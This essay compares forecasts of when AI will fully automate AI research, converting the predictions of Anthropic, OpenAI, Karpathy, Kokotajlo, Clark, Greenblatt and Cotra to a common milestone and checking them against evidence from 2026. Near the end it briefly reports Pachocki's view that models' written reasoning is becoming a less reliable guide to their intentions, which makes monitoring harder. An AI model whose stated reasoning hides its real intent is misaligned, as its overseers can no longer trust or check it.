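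Dario Amodei also restated his view in January 2026, arguing in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI may arrive in as little as one to two years (Fortune, 2026). That range starts around the time Anthropic had predicted in March 2025 and ends a year later. In February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there."

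Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who has since left, gave a much later date, saying in 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was about a decade away. According to Chan and colleagues, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the same year that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away," but that estimate is too vague to convert.

| Speaker | Said in | Milestone | Date | Probability | Conditions |
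|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "We expect" | None stated |
| Altman and Pachocki | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | "Plausible" | Since September 2026, human control |
| Karpathy | 2025 | AGI | About 2035 | – | – |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Powerful AI | Early 2027 to early 2028, at the soonest | Possible | – |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | 50% | Unclear whether it allowed for slowdowns |
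| Clark | May 2026 | AI able to train its successor without humans | End of 2027; end of 2028 | 30%; about 60% | None stated |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | November 2026 | AI able to replace a company's researchers | 2027 | "Likely" | No deliberate slowdown |

### The dates converted to full automation

The forecasters and models provide a short and a long estimate for each gap between milestones:

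| Gap | Short estimate | Long estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder to full automation | 6 months, half of Kokotajlo's year from automated coder to TED-AI | 4 years, the longest step from 90% to 99% in Kwa's model |
| Successor built without humans to full automation | None, if AIs build it at the usual pace | 2.5 years, from Cotra's dates for adequacy, parity and supremacy |
| Full automation to powerful AI or AGI | 1 month, in Greenblatt's reconstruction of Anthropic's view | 3 years, from Greenblatt's own medians |

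Clark's odds pass 50% around September 2028 if they rise evenly during that year. OpenAI's date for its researcher needs no conversion if "fully automated" means that research could continue without people. If people still choose the projects, the researcher is closer to an automated coder, and the long estimate applies. The converted dates below use these gaps, and none of the speakers has endorsed them.

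| Speaker | Date given | Full automation, short gaps | Full automation, long gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Early 2027 | February 2027 | Already past |
| Altman and Pachocki | March 2028 | March 2028 | March 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Mid-2028 | End of 2028 | Mid-2029, his date for TED-AI |
| Clark | September 2028 | September 2028 | Early 2031 |
| Karpathy | About 2035 | About 2035 | About 2032 |
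| Spread | About 8 years | About 8 years | 5 to 6 years |
| Spread without Karpathy | 1.5 years | Almost 2 years | More than 5 years |

(Amodei's range of January 2026 is left out because it gives only the soonest dates. The spread with long gaps counts Anthropic's date as November 2026.)

Converting the forecasts to a common definition narrows the spread of dates by at most about a third, and all of that reduction comes from Karpathy. His date is late, but his milestone is harder than full automation, so he could expect full automation several years before 2035. Anthropic's milestone is also harder, so converting its already early date moves it even earlier. The other forecasts use easier milestones, so their dates move later. Without Karpathy, the forecasts therefore disagree more under the common definition than under their original ones.

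Greenblatt's three-year gap between full automation and powerful AI can't apply to Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI in early 2027, because it would put full automation in 2024. Anyone who expects powerful AI that early has to believe it will follow full automation within months. Greenblatt bases his gap on a different view of how AI progress works, and he would not expect it to hold if powerful AI came that soon.

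Similar dates can also hide disagreement when they refer to different milestones. In April 2026, the dates for OpenAI's researcher and Kokotajlo's automated coder were a few months apart, but if OpenAI means full automation, its goal was nine to fifteen months earlier than Kokotajlo's forecast for the same event. By November, Kokotajlo's group thought an AI able to replace a company's researchers would likely arrive in 2027, so these outside forecasters now expect the technology before OpenAI's target date.

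### Clark, Greenblatt and Cotra on 2028

Clark's forecast can be compared directly with that of Greenblatt, an outsider, because both give probabilities for the end of 2028. Clark gives about 60%, while Greenblatt gave perhaps 26% for full automation and 30% for parity, the point at which losing the AIs would hurt more than losing the staff. The two forecasters differ by about 30 points, far more than the four points between Greenblatt's two milestones.

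Some of the 30-point gap may still come from the definition. Clark argues that even uncreative AIs could improve themselves, though more slowly than AIs with new ideas, so his milestone may not require the usual pace of progress. In that case it is closer to Cotra's "adequacy", the point at which AIs alone could make some progress, which she expected by about early 2028. Clark and Cotra might therefore agree about when AI could first build a successor, and neither might disagree with anyone about how good the process would be. Asking Clark for his odds that AIs alone would keep up at least 75% of the present pace would show how much of the gap remains under a shared definition.

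Clark's figures are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's prediction, which he had confirmed in September 2025. He does not expect a self-built successor in 2026 and gives it a 30% chance in 2027, which comes to about 10% by the end of April if spread evenly over the year. Powerful AI should be able to do AI research and much more, so his odds of powerful AI by then should be no higher than 10%. That figure is much closer to Greenblatt's 6% than to the odds implied by a company expectation. Either Clark changed his mind within eight months or he never considered the prediction more likely than not.

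### Six percent against fifty

Greenblatt's dispute with Anthropic shows most clearly how much disagreement can remain under a shared definition. Writing for Redwood Research in November 2025, he specified what powerful AI would be able to automate and gave it about a 6% chance of arriving by a set deadline. He attributed an estimate of roughly 50% to Anthropic. Both figures concern the same event by the same date, so different milestones cannot explain the difference.

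His main argument was that powerful AI in early 2027 required progress far faster than any trend he knew. METR's trend implied that by the end of 2026 AIs would complete 16-hour test tasks half the time and three-hour ones 80% of the time. He halved the 16-hour figure to allow for the messier work inside an AI company. In the timeline he built for Anthropic, AIs could complete most engineering tasks that take many months by September 2026. To get from his estimate of 1.5 hours in October 2025 to, say, three months of full-time work, the task length would have to double more than eight times in eleven months. That is one doubling every 40 days, compared with about one every six months in his own projection.

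He considered several reasons why progress might beat the trend:

- AI could speed up its own development. Greenblatt agreed that this would eventually happen, but he expected a large effect only once AI could do much more of the work.
- Time horizons could grow faster than exponentially. For engineering to be automated by the end of 2026, the acceleration would have had to arrive almost entirely within the next two doublings, which he thought would fit the past data only with contrived parameters.
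- Companies could learn to scale up reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. He argued against this in a separate essay.
- Someone could make a breakthrough. He guessed that breakthroughs big enough to break the trend in software engineering come about once a decade.

If breakthroughs happen once per decade on average, the chance of one in the 17 months to the end of March 2027 is about 13%. Greenblatt thought powerful AI by then would probably require a breakthrough, so the 6% chance he gave it implies that somewhat under half of such breakthroughs would be enough to produce it in time.

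The objection Greenblatt took most seriously was that the trends are the wrong basis for a forecast. In the eighteen months to late 2025, AIs went from barely working as software agents to being decent at it. Someone looking directly at that change might expect another eighteen months to bring powerful AI, particularly if companies began training for long tasks. Greenblatt conceded that the trend had a short history and that time horizon might be a poor measure to extrapolate. This made him less certain, and he gave more weight to the possibility that engineers would become over ten times as fast by the end of 2026. He thought even that would probably not bring powerful AI by early 2027.

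The outcome in 2027 will be weaker evidence than it may seem. If powerful AI does not arrive, that result will favor Greenblatt by less than two to one, because it had a 94% chance under a 6% forecast and a 50% chance under a 50% forecast. If powerful AI does arrive, the result will favor Anthropic by more than eight to one. The intermediate steps are therefore more informative than whether powerful AI arrives by the deadline.

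### The 2026 milestones and what happened

| Month | Timeline that would fit Anthropic's prediction | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March | AI does most day-long engineering tasks; engineers 1.8x as fast | A 12-hour horizon on METR's tests, or perhaps 4 to 6 hours on company tasks |
| June | Most two-week tasks; almost 3x | Kokotajlo's estimate in August was 2x for coding |
| September | Most tasks of many months; about 5x | In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded alone at 35% of tasks of 4 to 8 hours |
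| October or November | Huge, easily checked programs written from scratch | AI rebuilt some programs that would take a person weeks |
| December | All research engineering | In August, Anthropic rated none of its AI R&D as fully autonomous |

The timeline was slightly too fast in March and far too fast by September. Estimates of how much AI speeds up engineers vary too much to establish this on their own. Anthropic's staff reported a 4x speedup in the spring, which would put the company ahead of the June row, while AI Futures Project cites a private estimate by Greenblatt of only 1.7x for AI R&D labor as a whole. Success rates are better evidence. Even if OpenAI's are too low by a factor of two, tasks of four to eight hours are far shorter than tasks that take many months.

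AI came closest to the timeline on programs that are easy to check. Clark's *Import AI 467* and the issue before it covered much of the year's evidence on long tasks, including MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI and METR in which an AI has to rebuild a program from its behavior, without seeing the source code. Claude Opus 4.7 completed one task that Epoch AI and METR thought would take a person between 2 and 17 weeks. It took 14 hours and cost $251. Of the 25 programs, 17 had at least one perfect run. Greenblatt's example for that autumn, a full rewrite of the compiler for the programming language Rust, was harder, but the MirrorCode results were much nearer to it than the results on ordinary research work were.

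Greenblatt also underestimated the pace of progress. He had expected December 2026 to look like the March row, with engineers 1.75x as fast. METR's time-horizon trend was supposed to reach 16 hours at the end of the year, but METR reported at least that for a model it evaluated in March. Greenblatt's median forecast for full automation has since moved from January 2034 to about mid-2031.

A rough comparison suggests that events were moving faster than Greenblatt expected but slower than Anthropic expected. The timeline he built for Anthropic runs about 1.7 times as fast as AI 2027's schedule. In August, AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of AI 2027's speed, or about half the speed of Anthropic's timeline. Greenblatt had expected a quarter to a third of the speed of Anthropic's timeline. AI Futures Project's estimate averages many kinds of prediction over a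 longer period, so it is a poor guide to any single month.

With progress at half speed, the prediction for early 2027 looks very likely to fail, though Greenblatt generously reads its deadline as July 2027. He had written that even if the timeline held through June 2026, he would raise his odds of powerful AI by early 2027 only to about 15%. The timeline did not hold, but faster progress than he expected should still shorten the forecasts of people who shared his view, and he said in advance that it would shorten his own.

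### Goals, possibilities and conditions

Some apparent disagreement over dates comes from people repeating a goal as a prediction. In OpenAI's livestream, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A*, Pachocki called March 2028 an internal goal and Altman called it "plausible." Bellan (2025) reported this as something the company will have, in *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. Chan and colleagues cite her article for their claim that Altman "expects" an automated researcher by 2028. The Information called Pachocki's dates a "very specific prediction."

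A goal date and a median forecast can differ by a year or more. Suppose OpenAI's leaders privately saw a 30% chance of meeting their goal by March 2028. Their estimate would reach 50% in November 2028 if it rose as quickly as Clark's does during 2028, or around the end of 2029 if it rose at Greenblatt's pace of about one percentage point a month. A reader who treated the goal as a median would then overstate OpenAI's disagreement with Greenblatt by up to almost two years.

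Articles also differed in how they reported the dates in Amodei's January essay. One reported that powerful AI may come as soon as the next one to two years. On the same day, another in Fortune (2026) reported that AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years." "As soon as" gives the earliest date and "within" gives the latest, so someone who thinks 2035 most likely could accept the first claim but not the second.

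Clark's forecast changed less. He wrote of a model that is *able* to train its successor, while Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described a model "fully training its successor." A company might have a model with this ability and choose not to use it that way. The distinction now matters in practice because AI companies paused some of their training in 2026, and some people who give early dates are asking for the means to slow down. Roughly 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." According to Clark, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and chief scientists from several companies.

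Kokotajlo's forecasts since August 2026 assume no deliberate slowdown, but Kahn reports that Pachocki wrote in September that he expects voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace and hopes they do. Even if the two agreed about the technology, Pachocki should still expect a later date than Kokotajlo forecasts. OpenAI restated its March 2028 goal the same weekend Pachocki wrote this, but did not say how much delay the goal allows for.

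A pause may also delay research less than its announcement suggests. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, and within a week the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. By the company's percentages, total computing power for reinforcement learning fell by only about 2%. The loss to research was probably larger, because work on older models may be less valuable.

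### What people still disagree about

Even with a single definition and careful reading, several disagreements about AI itself remain. The most important is whether research taste will lag far behind coding. Clark, who shares Anthropic's view that most progress is incremental, thinks AI research is more like building with Lego than discovering general relativity. He doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but thinks it may not need to.

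Under Cotra's 25% limit, this dispute depends on how much of the pace of progress comes from rare insights. If the share is less than a quarter, AIs that never have such an insight could still fully automate AI R&D by her definition. If it is half, as it might be over a decade that includes a new architecture, AIs would have to produce such insights themselves. Nobody has measured the share, and it would differ between a year of steady scaling and a year with a breakthrough.

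The evidence on originality was mixed in 2026. When Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research without human steering, the agents settled on a narrow approach early, had trouble abandoning it, and failed to act on feedback. Clark called the result a somewhat bearish signal for short timelines and wrote that "the singularity could be delayed." Soon afterward, OpenAI announced that a version of Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. Clark found it hard to dismiss this as engineering. However, people had chosen the problems, and choosing problems is a large part of research taste.

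People disagree about how much extra labor helps when experiments have to wait for chips. OpenAI expects chips to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. People also disagree about how many chips a company will be able to afford. Patel estimates, in an essay that Clark summarizes, that if one leading AI chip could run a human-level software engineer, the chip should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the present price. Research would then compete for chips with every business that wanted to use the same AI.

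A company that expects powerful AI soon may still limit how many chips it buys. Amodei said in February that he was confident of reaching the technical milestone soon, yet Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was spending more cautiously than the largest technology companies because a slight miscalculation could ruin it. He could believe his date and still spend cautiously, since revenue could lag behind the technology. If most companies reason as he does, computing power will grow more slowly than their technical forecasts alone would justify.

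People also disagree about how long the last tasks will take to automate. Greenblatt expects full automation to require a tail of skills that most medium-length tasks don't. He also notes that AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating all of them. Clark describes an example of such a gap in PostTrainBench, which tests how well AIs can improve small language models through further training. In April 2026 the best AIs scored 25% to 28%, against 51% for the versions that human experts had made. Clark considered the AIs' scores already quite meaningful, because the experts work at leading laboratories. A skeptic could reply that the remaining half may be harder.

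One of the last tasks left to people may be checking the AIs' work. Pachocki expects progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring," partly because the reasoning that models write down is becoming a less reliable guide to what they intend. If the AIs would go wrong without people checking, removing the staff would slow progress and the company would not meet Cotra's definition. If the AIs would do fine but the company couldn't be sure of it, AI R&D would be fully automated by her definition even while people were still checking everything.

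How quickly one milestone follows another depends on the strength of feedback, meaning how much AI speeds up the development of better AI. Clark told Axios that, if anything, "the speed will accelerate further." Greenblatt expects only limited feedback from faster engineering alone. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which is evidence that some feedback has begun, but a single doubling doesn't show whether the next will come sooner.

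Clark's strongest evidence for feedback is a test in which Anthropic's models speed up the training of a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9x in May 2025 to 52x in April 2026, while a person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. But the test uses a tiny model on ordinary processors, and a large company's training code has far less waste left to remove. AI Futures Project became slightly more cautious in August, when it changed its model to include the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software. This lowered the estimated chance of very fast progress after the automated coder.

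### If the gaps are longer

The conversion gaps come mostly from Kokotajlo, Lifland, Greenblatt and Cotra, who all take seriously the idea that automated research could lead quickly to much more capable AI. Karpathy may not, and someone who expects gradual progress could put ten years between an AI that replaces programmers and one that replaces the whole research staff. The four forecasters' gaps might therefore understate how much of the disagreement comes from definitions.

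Not all of the evidence depends on that outlook. Kwa's model includes some feedback, but most of its four-year gap comes from the difficulty of the last tasks rather than from an assumption of rapid feedback.

Assuming a longer gap between full automation and AGI would bring some people's dates closer together and move others further apart. If Karpathy expected full automation seven years before AGI, his date for it would be 2028, the same as OpenAI's on the strong reading. But he would then have to believe that a laboratory could do without its researchers in 2028 and that its AIs would still need seven years to reach AGI. He would still disagree sharply with Clark about what follows full automation, even though their dates for it would match.

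On the weak reading of OpenAI's goal, a ten-year gap puts full automation in 2038. Pachocki's and Karpathy's dates would then be about as far apart as before, but in the opposite order. Anthropic's date leaves no room for a long gap, because the event that has to come first has not happened. Anthropic and Greenblatt would also still disagree, because their probabilities need no conversion.
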